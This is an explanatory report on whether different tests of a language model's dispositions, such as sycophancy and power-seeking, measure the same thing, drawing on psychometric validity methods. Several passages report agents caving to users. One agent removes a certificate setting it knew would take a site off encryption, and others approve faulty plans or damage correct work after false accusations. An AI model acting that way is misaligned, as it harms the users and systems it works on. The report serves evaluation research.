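# Do different tests of an AI model's dispositions measure the same thing? Convergent validity across likelihood scores, written answers and agent behaviour

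## Three ways to measure a model's dispositions

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It writes by drawing from those probabilities, one token at a time. Researchers test these models for capabilities, such as solving an equation or finding a bug, and for dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. For example, a model may be able to spot a user's mistake but tend not to mention it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do, and calls a disposition a "propensity". Its battery covers 28 propensities, including risk aversion, agreeableness and the need for power.

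Researchers measure a model's dispositions mainly through the probabilities it assigns to answers, the text it writes, and what it does as an agent, when it uses tools to take a series of actions that affect what happens next. All three methods can produce scores with the same label, but researchers still have to check whether those scores measure the same thing.

A disposition is what psychologists call a construct, a property that cannot be observed directly and that a measure aims to capture. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) treats a disposition as a position on a scale and estimates it from the pattern of a model's right and wrong answers to many items. One item used to estimate risk aversion offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second offer is the right choice because it is worth the most on average ($15,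 against $10 and $5). A reckless model would wrongly choose the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one the certain $10. A model can therefore make errors because it has too much or too little risk aversion, whereas more capability never makes it do worse.

A method is the combination of answer format, environment and scorer used to obtain a score. The environment is included because it can change the score a lot. In a test of whether agents save a user's claim to their notes and later make mistakes because of it, GLM-5.1 had a failure rate of 69.6% in one agent framework and 20.7% in another, according to *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026).

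### One faulty plan, three scores

Sycophancy is a useful example because researchers have measured it in every format. It usually means that a model adapts its output to please the user, even when the result is flawed or wrong. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure it and counts five approaches, including putting user biographies in the prompt and having a second model label the replies. The studies it covers also use different concepts of sycophancy, which limits comparison between them.

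Suppose a user wants to move a company's customer database to a new server on Friday evening and delete the old copy before anyone has checked the new one. The plan is bad, but the user likes it.

For a likelihood score, the tester writes out the plan and the user's high opinion of it, then adds the question "Is it safe to delete the old copy first, (A) yes or (B) no?" The tester reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token, without having the model write a reply. Say they are 0.60 and 0.20, with the rest going to other tokens. Dividing 0.60 by their sum gives a probability of 0.75 for "yes". If the same question without the user's opinion gives 0.30, the opinion has raised the probability of "yes" by 0.45. The score is either one such probability or the difference between two, each measured at one point in one text, and a benchmark averages it over many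 questions.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores its opinion questions by the rate at which a model mirrors the user's stated view, without the subtraction. Unless the test pairs each opinion with its opposite, this rate does not distinguish a model that shifts toward the user's view from one that already leaned that way.

For a free-text measure, the user sends the plan and asks what the model thinks of it. The model writes a few paragraphs, and a person, a set of rules or another model (an LLM judge) grades them. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) uses keyword rules to grade the replies to 4,950 prompts, giving 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. The score is the average grade, so a model that always hedges can get the same 0.5 as one that praises half the plans and rejects the other half.

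The judge that scores the replies can also be wrong. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had four people label 48 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the majority label was 0.70, while the people's agreement with each other averaged 0.63. The judge's result is respectable, but people do not fully agree on what caving looks like.

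To measure a behaviour rate, the tester gives the model tools to open the migration script, list the backups, and approve or reject the change. The user asks it to look over the plan and put it through. The tester runs the same situation 40 times and counts the runs in which the model approves the change. If it approves in 14, the rate is 35%. A run in which the model writes a careful warning and then approves the change counts the same as one in which it approves cheerfully.

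*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) documents an example of that last possibility. Its benchmark of 365 agent tasks tests responses to false accusations, which are closely related to faulty plans. In each task, the agent's work is correct, but a later message blames it for a failure, and the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, an infrastructure leader blames the certificate setting that lets a website serve encrypted pages. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that removing the setting would take the site off encryption, but it still removed the setting.

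### Where the cheap tests came from

The earliest of these likelihood tests looked for social bias. CrowS-Pairs (2020), which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues list among evaluations of propensities, checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a matching sentence about another group. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published a much wider set of tests, including some for sycophancy, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They had language models write the questions, so they could produce tests for many behaviours quickly. In the sycophancy questions, the user gives a short biography before asking for an opinion. Batzner and colleagues quote one that begins "I am a 38 year old PhD candidate in computer science at MIT". *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues found larger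 models more often repeated the answer the user preferred.

Researchers still use the questions. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used the ones on advanced AI risk, both with the original answer options and with the options removed so that the model had to write its own answer.

With fixed options, a tester can score thousands of questions without reading any output, whereas every agent run needs a fresh environment, working tools and a way to check afterwards what the agent changed. Testers therefore tend to use fixed-option tests in place of agent runs. But a low sycophancy score is good evidence that a deployed agent will stand up to its user only if the two measures agree closely.

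Existing work gives reasons to doubt that the three methods measure the same thing. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that many disposition tests ask "what would you do" outside any situation with consequences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that models' stated preferences often differ from what they do. Mao and colleagues criticize earlier sycophancy studies for stopping before the tool call that follows the reply. The size of the gap for a given disposition still has to be measured.

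### Reliable and still wrong

Three ideas from psychological testing help here. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result when repeated. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, imagines a thermometer that is useless for detecting a fever because it gives one healthy person three different readings, ranging from 95.1°F to 103.2°F. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same construct. For example, a thermometer under the tongue and another in the ear should identify the same people as feverish. Discriminant validity is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different constructs. If the ear thermometer agreed as closely with the thermostat on the wall as with the other thermometer, one would suspect that it was measuring room temperature.

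A tester can repeat a measure on a model by running the same prompt again, rewording it without changing the sense, or comparing different questions about the same disposition. Lin treats these as separate forms of reliability, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Hägele and colleagues sampled most questions at least 30 times, and on a question about disconnection Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time. A tester can suppress that variation by always taking the most probable token. Lin warns that this setting gives the steadiest scores but may be the least like ordinary use.

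Poor reliability limits how much convergence a study can find. Researchers usually measure convergence with the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. A measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A sycophancy test with a reliability of 0.40 could therefore correlate at most about 0.63 with agent behaviour, even if the behaviour rate had no error.

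A test can give consistent results without measuring what it is meant to measure. In another of Lin's examples, a clinical thermometer placed in boiling water shows its maximum reading every time, although the water is hotter than that. In the database case, the agreeing answer was "yes", so a model with a general habit of saying yes would score as sycophantic every time it was asked. Lin cites work that found such a habit, in which models agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts.

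Gupta and colleagues found a subtler case in SycEval, a benchmark in which a scripted user objects to the model's answer. SycEval reported that models cave more often when the objection comes before they answer than when it comes afterwards. But at the two weakest of the four strengths of objection, only the "before" script named a particular answer for the model to adopt. Gupta and colleagues wrote the missing script, an objection after the answer that also names one. Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. With naming held equal, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five combinations of model and question format. The original gap would presumably have been similar on every rerun, even though it did not measure the effect of timing alone.

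Low failure rates can also mislead, because they may reflect a lack of capability rather than firmness. Of the six small models in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Gemma-4-E4B-it had the lowest average failure rate, but the paper attributes its low rates to weak tool use. Its tool calls appeared as text in more than a quarter of its replies, compared with at most 3.1% for the other small models.

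Psychologists call such differences, which come from the method and not the construct, method variance. A second method helps because it is unlikely to share the first one's flaws. A yes-saying habit inflates scores on a yes-or-no test but has no obvious effect on a count of deleted databases. If both methods rank the same models highest, sycophancy becomes a better explanation than either method's flaws. Both could still be measuring something broader, such as carelessness. To rule that out, the standard design, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, measures several constructs with each of several methods.

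"Discriminant validity" has different meanings in different papers. In this report, it concerns whether a scale also responds to something other than the construct it is meant to measure. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) uses the term for its finding that chatbots set up to be more sycophantic scored higher than chatbots set up to be less so. This is a useful check that the scale responds to sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether the scale also responds to other traits, such as warmth.

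### What "do they agree?" can mean

Suppose three models have likelihood scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on a set of faulty plans, and as agents they approve 2%, 5% and 9% of the same plans. Both measures rank the models in the same order, so either could be used to choose the least sycophantic one. But reading the likelihood score as an approval rate would greatly overestimate how often the models approve faulty plans, since the model that scores 0.6 approves only 9% of them.

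Suppose a model endorses 30 of 100 plans in its written answers and approves 30 of the same 100 when it acts as an agent. The two sets of 30 could have no plan in common, so matching rates don't show that the written answer about a plan predicts whether the agent will approve it. Agreement can therefore mean that models rank in the same order, that one model's score on an item predicts its behaviour on the matching item, or that the absolute rates match. A study can find any one of these without the others.

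For 14 models, Mao and colleagues report how often the agent accepted the false accusation and how often it damaged correct work. Another model judged acceptance from the full record of each run. To detect damage, the researchers replayed later events on the files and services the agent left behind. The two measures rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96 calculated from the published rates. However, both measures come from the same runs in the same environment, which makes agreement more likely.

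A model's rate of accepting the accusation can differ from its rate of damaging work. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted the accusation in 3.53% of runs and damaged work in 12.50%, so using acceptance to estimate damage would have understated it by a factor of about 3.5. For Qwen-3.5-9B, it would have overstated damage, since the model accepted the accusation in 68.73% of runs and damaged work in 60.00%. One behaviour can also occur without the other in the same run. Sonnet 5 must have damaged work without accepting the accusation in at least 8.97% of its runs, the difference between its two rates. Grok 4.5 accepted the blame but left the work intact in 6.41% of its runs.

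Some differences in measured rates come from how answers are counted. Gupta and colleagues draw 20 answers per question because caving is often a minority response. If a model caves in 20% of draws, its most likely answer is still to hold firm, and a tester who records only that answer will report 0%. Probabilities, sampled answers and the top answer can therefore give two or three different figures for the same tendency.

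The kind of agreement that matters depends on how the results will be used. A company choosing between two models may need only tests that rank them in the same order. A team looking for the situations in which its agent gives in needs a test that predicts the agent's behaviour on each item. Someone deciding whether an agent may approve changes unattended needs an accurate estimate of how often the behaviour occurs, which even a high correlation between tests doesn't guarantee.

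## The multitrait-multimethod design and its arithmetic

Two measures of sycophancy can agree because both reflect carelessness, so a single correlation doesn't show what they measure. A correlation between two dispositions is just as ambiguous. Suppose a tester measures sycophancy and power-seeking (a tendency to acquire more access, resources or influence than a task needs), both with multiple-choice questions, and finds a correlation of 0.5 across many models. This might be because the two dispositions go together or because some models tend to choose option A.

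Psychologists had the same problem with tests of people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, noted that researchers mostly published results for either one trait measured by two methods or several traits measured by one method. They proposed instead measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulating every correlation. They called each test a "trait-method unit" because its score depends on both the trait and the method.

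### The cells and the criteria

A tester who measures both sycophancy and power-seeking by likelihood score, free text and behaviour rate gets six scores for every model. These form 15 pairs, and each pair gives one correlation across the models. The two scores in a pair may share a trait, a method or neither.

| What the two scores share | Original name | Example | Number of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
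| Disposition only | monotrait-heteromethod | sycophancy by likelihood score, sycophancy by behaviour rate | 6 |
| Method only | heterotrait-monomethod | sycophancy and power-seeking, both by likelihood score | 3 |
| Neither | heterotrait-heteromethod | sycophancy by likelihood score, power-seeking by behaviour rate | 6 |

The matrix also has a diagonal of six reliabilities, one for each measure.

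Campbell and Fiske called the correlations between different measures of one trait validity values, and they set four requirements. The first concerns convergence: validity values must be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. The other three concern discrimination. Each validity value should exceed the correlations that its two measures have with scores sharing neither their trait nor their method. It should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should correlate with each other in the same pattern whatever the method. For example, if sycophancy correlates more strongly with power-seeking than with caution in the written answers, it should do so in the behaviour rates too.

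Two dispositions have only one relationship between them, so a tester needs a third to check the pattern of relationships. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists a related check, that the average correlation between dispositions should be about as high under one method as under another. This check works even with two dispositions.

Campbell and Fiske thought it almost too obvious to mention that a validity value should be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, yet they found that published tests often failed this requirement. It is harder for a validity value to exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. In Campbell and Fiske's made-up example, the measures from two of the three methods failed this second requirement, a result they thought was probably typical of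 real data.

### One design, two sets of results

Both matrices below contain invented numbers. Parentheses mark the reliabilities and bold marks the validity values. "Syc" stands for sycophancy and "Pow" for power-seeking.

In this first matrix, the dispositions account for most of the variation:

| | Syc, likelihood | Pow, likelihood | Syc, text | Pow, text | Syc, behaviour | Pow, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
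| Syc, likelihood | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Pow, likelihood | 0.30 | (0.65) | | | | |
| Syc, text | **0.64** | 0.14 | (0.80) | | | |
| Pow, text | 0.16 | **0.56** | 0.32 | (0.80) | | |
| Syc, behaviour | **0.56** | 0.12 | **0.56** | 0.14 | (0.58) | |
| Pow, behaviour | 0.14 | **0.49** | 0.14 | **0.56** | 0.21 | (0.58) |

The lowest validity value (0.49) is higher than the highest correlation between the two dispositions (0.32), so every validity value is higher than the correlations it is compared with, as it should be. The two dispositions correlate weakly (0.12 to 0.16) when measured by different methods, and slightly more strongly when measured by the same method.

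In the second matrix, method variance dominates:

| | Syc, likelihood | Pow, likelihood | Syc, text | Pow, text | Syc, behaviour | Pow, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syc, likelihood | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Pow, likelihood | 0.60 | (0.65) | | | | |
| Syc, text | **0.16** | 0.04 | (0.80) | | | |
| Pow, text | 0.04 | **0.16** | 0.68 | (0.80) | | |
| Syc, behaviour | **0.12** | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.03 | (0.58) | |
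| Pow, behaviour | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.03 | **0.12** | 0.51 | (0.58) |

The reliabilities haven't changed, so repeating the tests wouldn't reveal the problem. But a model's sycophancy score in one format now barely predicts its sycophancy score in another. With a correlation of 0.12, one score accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the other. The validity values still exceed the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor format, so the tests still measure a shared disposition to a small degree.

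A tester who had only the free-text scores would see sycophancy and power-seeking correlate at 0.68 and might conclude that a model that behaves badly in one way does so in every way. Campbell and Fiske describe a real case like this. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes toward fathers and toward bosses correlated at 0.64, but attitudes toward bosses correlated at −0.10 between the interviews and a checklist of descriptive traits. The interviews alone would suggest a general attitude to authority.

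The same problem appears in a 1937 study of rats, which measured hunger and thirst with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. In the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). Hunger in the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger in the box. Researchers called this effect of the shared equipment an "apparatus factor". Two dispositions measured in the same agent environment could correlate for the same reason.

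Tests can also fail because they correlate too strongly with measures of something else. A 1930s test of "social intelligence" had subtests on memory, comprehension and vocabulary, which correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31. Their correlations with a general mental-alertness test, even on different kinds of task, were 0.29 to 0.40, so there was no sign of a separate social intelligence. A sycophancy test could fail in the same way if it mostly measured how capable a model is.

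The best data Campbell and Fiske could find were ratings of 124 trainee clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by staff, teammates and the trainees themselves. For assertiveness, one of the most successful traits, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at 0.46. Self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness. A validity value near 0.5 was about the best that independent methods achieved for human personality in 1959, which is a useful comparison for results from language models.

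Agreement between two methods is better evidence of validity when the methods are more independent. Campbell and Fiske treated reliability and validity as two ends of one scale, with reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a multiple-choice question is close to the reliability end. Comparing its answer probabilities with a written reply is a stronger check of validity, but both methods still use the same question. An agent task also changes the situation, and it changes the scorer unless the same LLM judge grades both the written replies and the agent runs.

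### Splitting a score into parts

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye and thought summary statistics premature. Later researchers turned the idea into a factor model, which treats each score as a sum:

score = (a × disposition) + (m × method) + error

The loadings *a* and *m* measure how strongly the disposition and the method affect the score. When all variables are standardized, the statistical model predicts each correlation in the matrix from these loadings.

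The two invented matrices come from this formula. In the first, the likelihood and free-text scores for sycophancy each load 0.8 on sycophancy and 0.4 on their own method. They share only the disposition, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The likelihood score for power-seeking loads 0.7 on power-seeking and 0.4 on its method, and the two dispositions correlate at 0.25. The two likelihood scores therefore correlate at 0.30, with 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.14 coming from the correlation between the dispositions and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 from the shared method.

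The second matrix swaps the two loadings of every score, so a score that loaded 0.8 on the disposition and 0.4 on the method now loads 0.4 on the disposition and 0.8 on the method. The likelihood scores for sycophancy and power-seeking then correlate at 0.60, and the method contributes 0.56 of the 0.60. Reliability is the sum of the squared loadings, here 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80, so the swap doesn't change it. A format's influence counts as reliable variation because it repeats every time the tester uses the format.

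Correlations are easy to calculate from loadings, but researchers have to estimate the loadings from the correlations, which often fails. The full model allows dispositions to correlate with each other, and methods too. With two dispositions and three methods, it has 16 unknowns: 12 loadings, one correlation between dispositions and three between methods. These can't all be worked out from 15 correlations. A third disposition would help, because it would raise the number of correlations to 36 and the number of unknowns only to 24.

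Having enough correlations doesn't guarantee that the full model can be fitted. Marsh and colleagues describe the model as a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one. The fitting procedure often fails to converge or gives an impossible estimate, such as a negative error variance. This happens even with data simulated from the model itself.

Researchers have tried simpler versions that assume the methods are unrelated, leave out one method factor, or represent methods only through correlated errors. These are easier to fit, but each restricts what a method effect can look like. For example, assuming unrelated methods would be doubtful for likelihood scores and written answers to the same questions, since the wording could push both in the same direction. Marsh and colleagues report that experts still don't agree on which version to use.

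Their own proposal is to measure each combination of trait and method with several separate indicators, use these to remove measurement error from the correlations, and then test each of the 1959 comparisons statistically. They demonstrate it on 18,047 students. Nobody has a sample of language models that large, so for now the plain matrix, with its reliabilities beside it, is probably more useful.

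### Noisy scores and few models

The limit that poor reliability sets on a correlation comes from a formula that takes in both measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose a likelihood score has a reliability of 0.9 and a behaviour rate a reliability of 0.4. The square root of 0.9 × 0.4 is 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.42. A reader who didn't know the reliabilities might take 0.42 for weak agreement.

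A tester can also reverse the formula, dividing 0.42 by 0.6 to recover 0.7. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. Its accuracy depends on the reliability estimates used. If the tester wrongly put the behaviour rate's reliability at 0.3, the corrected figure would be 0.81. The correction also does not remove method variance. In the method-dominated matrix, correcting the 0.12 between the likelihood and behaviour scores for sycophancy raises it only to 0.18.

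Behaviour rates are often the noisier measure because agent runs are expensive and testers can do only a few. Suppose models' true rates of approving a faulty plan average 10%, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 percentage points. With 40 runs per model, chance adds almost as much variation as the real differences, and reliability is about 0.53. With 200 runs, reliability is about 0.85.

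Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. If developers had all trained their models toward the same low rate, so that the standard deviation was only 2 points, 40 runs would give a reliability of about 0.15, even though the test itself would be no worse. Campbell and Fiske warned about this restriction of range, which they thought most dangerous when it affects some traits more than others. Developers may well have trained much harder against sycophancy than against some other dispositions, which would make sycophancy look like the less valid construct.

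In a correlation across models, each model is one data point, however many questions it answers, so more runs don't make up for having too few models. One comparison of self-reports with behaviour used 25 models. With that many, an observed correlation of 0.40 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69. That range runs from almost no agreement to better agreement than the trainee psychologists' self-ratings had with their teammates' ratings. With 100 models, the interval would still run from 0.22 to 0.55.

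The matrix requires more models because most of its requirements compare one correlation with another. In the first invented matrix, the likelihood score for sycophancy correlates at 0.56 with the behaviour rate for sycophancy and at 0.30 with the likelihood score for power-seeking. The first correlation is higher, as required, but with 25 models a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.28. If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. The tester would need about 75 models to get the p-value below the usual 0.05.

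Even these figures are too optimistic, because they assume that the models are independent. Models from one family typically share training data and methods, so their scores tend to be similar. In the extreme case, where 25 models are five families of five near-copies, the tester effectively has five data points, and the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.75 to 0.95.

### Personality questionnaires for language models

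An early application of the matrix to language models avoided this shortage by computing correlations within each model. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave models two questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Psychologists use both to measure the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The researchers later revised the preprint to include newer models. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), covers 18 models.

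Each prompt told the model to answer as a person with a short biography, such as someone who blogs about keeping an aquarium, and to rate a statement about itself on a five-point scale. The researchers used likelihood scores for the five options, not written answers. Combining 50 biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of presenting the scale gave 1,250 versions of each questionnaire. The researchers treated each version as one test-taker.

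Their thresholds were stricter than Campbell and Fiske's "large enough". Reliability had to reach 0.70 on three statistics. The two questionnaires' scores for the same trait had to correlate at 0.60 or more on average, and that average had to exceed the average correlation between different traits by at least 0.40.

All six base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, failed. Their average correlations between the two questionnaires ranged from −0.01 to 0.05. Of the 12 models with that training, five passed: Flan-PaLM at 62 and 540 billion parameters, a variant called Flan-PaLMChilla, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Mixtral's gap was exactly 0.40. Llama 2-Chat 70B and GPT-4o mini pass or fail depending on which of the preprint's figures one uses. Their gaps are 0.39 and 0.38 in its summary but 0.42 and 0.43 in its detailed results.

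GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84 across the questionnaires, which is strong convergence. But its scores for different traits correlated at 0.55, so it failed on discriminant validity. A persona's score on one trait tended to predict its scores on the others. A general tendency to describe some personas more favourably than others would produce this pattern, and a study that reported only convergence would have missed it.

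The passes support only limited conclusions. GPT-4o's average correlation of 0.90 means that when a change of biography or wording raised its extraversion score on one questionnaire, it usually raised the score on the other. This describes how GPT-4o responds to prompts, but doesn't show that the two questionnaires would put GPT-4o and Llama 2-Chat in the same order. The 1,250 test-takers also share 50 biographies, and Serapio-García and colleagues judged that this reuse gave too little independent variation for a conventional factor analysis.

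The larger problem is that the two questionnaires are almost the same method. In both, the model rates statements about itself on a five-point scale, in the voice of the same persona, and the researchers score the answers in the same way. A tendency to prefer high numbers or agreeable-sounding answers would therefore affect both. The thresholds don't rule this out, because they use only correlations between the two questionnaires and don't compare them with correlations between different traits on the same questionnaire.

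In one of Campbell and Fiske's matrices, scores on a personality inventory had an average correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings of themselves, but only 0.33 with ratings by other people. Campbell and Fiske attributed the higher figure partly to method variance shared by the inventory and the self-ratings.

Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledged the risk and added a check with free text. They had the largest model from each of four families write social media posts as various personas, then scored the personality expressed in the posts with separate software. Questionnaire scores and post scores correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

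This is better evidence, since written posts differ much more from a rating scale than a second questionnaire does. But the personas in this part of the study included explicit personality instructions, at nine levels from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. A model told to be extremely introverted will tend to say so on a questionnaire and also write like an introvert, so the correlation shows that the model follows the instruction in both formats. The extreme personas also widen the range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result may not hold for the same model without a persona, and none of the posts involved taking an action.

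A more recent proposal, *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), also borrows the matrix. It recasts nine existing metrics as distances in a shared three-dimensional geometric space. One of these metrics is how far a model's answers move when a tester rewords the question. The paper reports no new data, so its claim that the three dimensions are independent remains untested.

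### When the measures disagree

Campbell and Fiske expected many matrices to show no convergence, and they advised researchers to consider several explanations before abandoning a test. Suppose likelihood scores for sycophancy and rates of approving faulty plans correlate at only 0.1 across a set of models large and varied enough to rule out sample size and restricted range as causes. One of the measures may be bad, the two may measure different constructs, or the models may have no stable disposition to measure.

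A bad measure is the easiest of these to check. If it is unreliable, more runs or more questions should raise the correlation. A reliable measure can still be dominated by its method, like the scores in the second invented matrix, and it will then correlate strongly with measures of other dispositions in the same format. A likelihood test that mainly picks up yes-saying would show this pattern, and reversing half the questions, so that "no" becomes the sycophantic answer, should improve it.

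If the two tests measure different constructs, each may be sound. The user in the database example asked the agent to put the plan through, so a model that approves it may be following an instruction, whereas the multiple-choice question about the same plan contains no instruction. The approval rate could then be a good measure of obedience that has been mislabelled. If approval rates correlate strongly with obedience in chat, a measure with a different label and a different method, obedience is the better name. Campbell and Fiske give an example from a study in which people made up dialogue for pictures of groups. The best predictor of how much people disagreed with others in real discussions was how often their invented characters gave opinions, rather than how often those characters disagreed.

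The remaining possibility is that "sycophancy" doesn't name a single tendency in these models, or what Campbell and Fiske call "a functional unity". A model might reliably give in to users in chat and reliably resist them when it has tools. Both scores would then be accurate, but the tester couldn't predict much about one from the other.

This is hard to tell apart from a difference in constructs, because in both cases two reliable measures fail to agree. The most direct test is to change one feature of the situation at a time. If the plan, the user and the request stay the same, and giving the models tools changes their ranking on sycophancy, it is difficult to argue that the second test measures something else. The other dispositions in the matrix then help to rule out a method effect. If tools shift the same models' power-seeking scores in the same way, tools probably affect scores in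 general. If only sycophancy changes, the tendency itself probably depends on the situation.

Not everyone would call that a failure of measurement. Marsh and colleagues argue that the effects of method in the matrix are often informative in their own right, and the effect of giving a model tools is surely an example. The physicist Percy Bridgman took a stronger position in 1927, arguing that two ways of measuring something define two concepts, which should strictly have different names. Campbell and Fiske thought this too strict for psychology, where they asked only for some convergence between methods. But if sycophancy in chat and sycophancy with tools turn out to be unrelated, Bridgman's rule is the practical one, and testers should report the two results separately.

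## Likelihood scores and written answers compared on the same questions

The smallest change a tester can make to a method is to keep the question and change only how they read the model's answer. If the two readings disagree, the cause is easier to find than if one result came from an agent task, because the situation is the same.

### From token probabilities to a score

In the database example, the tester divided the probability that the reply's first token was "A" (0.60) by the total probability of "A" and "B" (0.80), which gave a likelihood score of 0.75 for "yes". Some testers record only the more likely letter.

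This division, known as renormalising, hides how likely the model was to answer with a letter at all. If "A" had a probability of 0.003 and "B" 0.001, the score would still be 0.75, although the model would start with some other token 99.6% of the time. Testers can make this visible by reporting the total probability of the options alongside the score.

The tester can also score whole answers instead of letters, by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens. Suppose the options are "Delete it" and "Keep it until someone has checked", with one token per word. The tokens in the first have probabilities 0.05 and 0.5, for a product of 0.025. Those in the second have probabilities 0.10, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, for a product of about 0.015. "Keep" is the likelier first word, but "Delete it" is the likelier complete answer, mainly because it is shorter. Testers often correct for length by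 taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.16 for deleting and 0.50 for keeping, so keeping now scores higher. All of these are likelihood scores, and papers don't always specify which one they report.

### How the written answer can differ

A model trained for conversation may begin with "Sure" or repeat part of the question before it gives a letter. The probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first position are then both small, and the larger one may not match the letter the model later gives. Similarly, a model that declines to give its opinion still assigns some probability to each letter, and renormalising those small probabilities produces a score that looks like an opinion.

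Reasoning before the answer is harder to deal with. The probability of the final answer is then an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

P(answer) = sum over possible reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(answer given that reasoning)

Suppose that 70% of the time the model's reasoning includes the fact that nobody has checked the new server, and the model then answers "yes" with probability 0.05. The other 30% of the time, the reasoning omits this fact and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.90. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.305, but the first-token score, read before any reasoning, might be 0.75. There are too many possible chains of reasoning to add up, so the tester has to estimate the overall probability by sampling.

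Models also tend to be biased toward certain letters or positions. If "yes" scores 0.75 as option A and 0.45 as option B, the tester can average the two scores to get 0.60. Written answers can have this bias too, so it is worth swapping the options in both formats.

Even when the model always begins with a letter, a probability and a most-likely answer can give opposite results. Here are two invented faulty plans, each with and without the user's praise for it:

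| | Probability of "yes" without praise | Probability of "yes" with praise | Change in probability | Change in most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.04 | no → yes |
| Plan 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 | none |

The praise changed the probability of "yes" ten times as much for Plan 2 as for Plan 1, but it changed the most likely answer only for Plan 1. A measure based on the most likely answer ignores any change that stays on one side of 0.50 and counts every crossing, however small, as a complete change. A tester who instead draws many answers at temperature 1, which samples from the model's probabilities unchanged, will get "yes" about 45% of the time on Plan 2, in agreement with the likelihood score. Lower temperatures make the most likely answer more frequent. At temperature 0.5, an answer with a probability of 0.75 appears 90% of the time.

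### First-token mismatch in 2024

The best-known comparison, *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on 414 opinion-survey questions. It asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, and compared the option letter most likely to begin the model's reply with the option chosen in the written reply. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies identified the option chosen in each written reply, with 99% accuracy on held-out examples.

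The likelihood-based and written answers differed 66.2% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 13.3% of the time for the 70-billion version. Refusals explain much of the mismatch, since the smallest model refused 51.4% of the questions, but a considerable share came from replies that did choose an option. Telling the models to begin their replies with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six.

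Showing the model an example of the required format often made its first-token choices and written answers disagree more. The example used dummy options and ended "Answer: C". After seeing it, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-token choice was "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the instruction only asked for a letter first. Its written answers were spread more evenly. A tester who saw only the first-token scores would have attributed opinions to the model that came largely from the template.

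Wang and colleagues also ran the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where mismatch ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. The six models still ranked in the same order by accuracy under both methods. The 7-billion Llama 2 had the highest mismatch, but its accuracy differed by only 6.1 points, at 41.0% from text and 34.9% from first tokens. Many of its mismatches presumably swapped one wrong answer for another, which lowers agreement on individual questions without changing overall accuracy.

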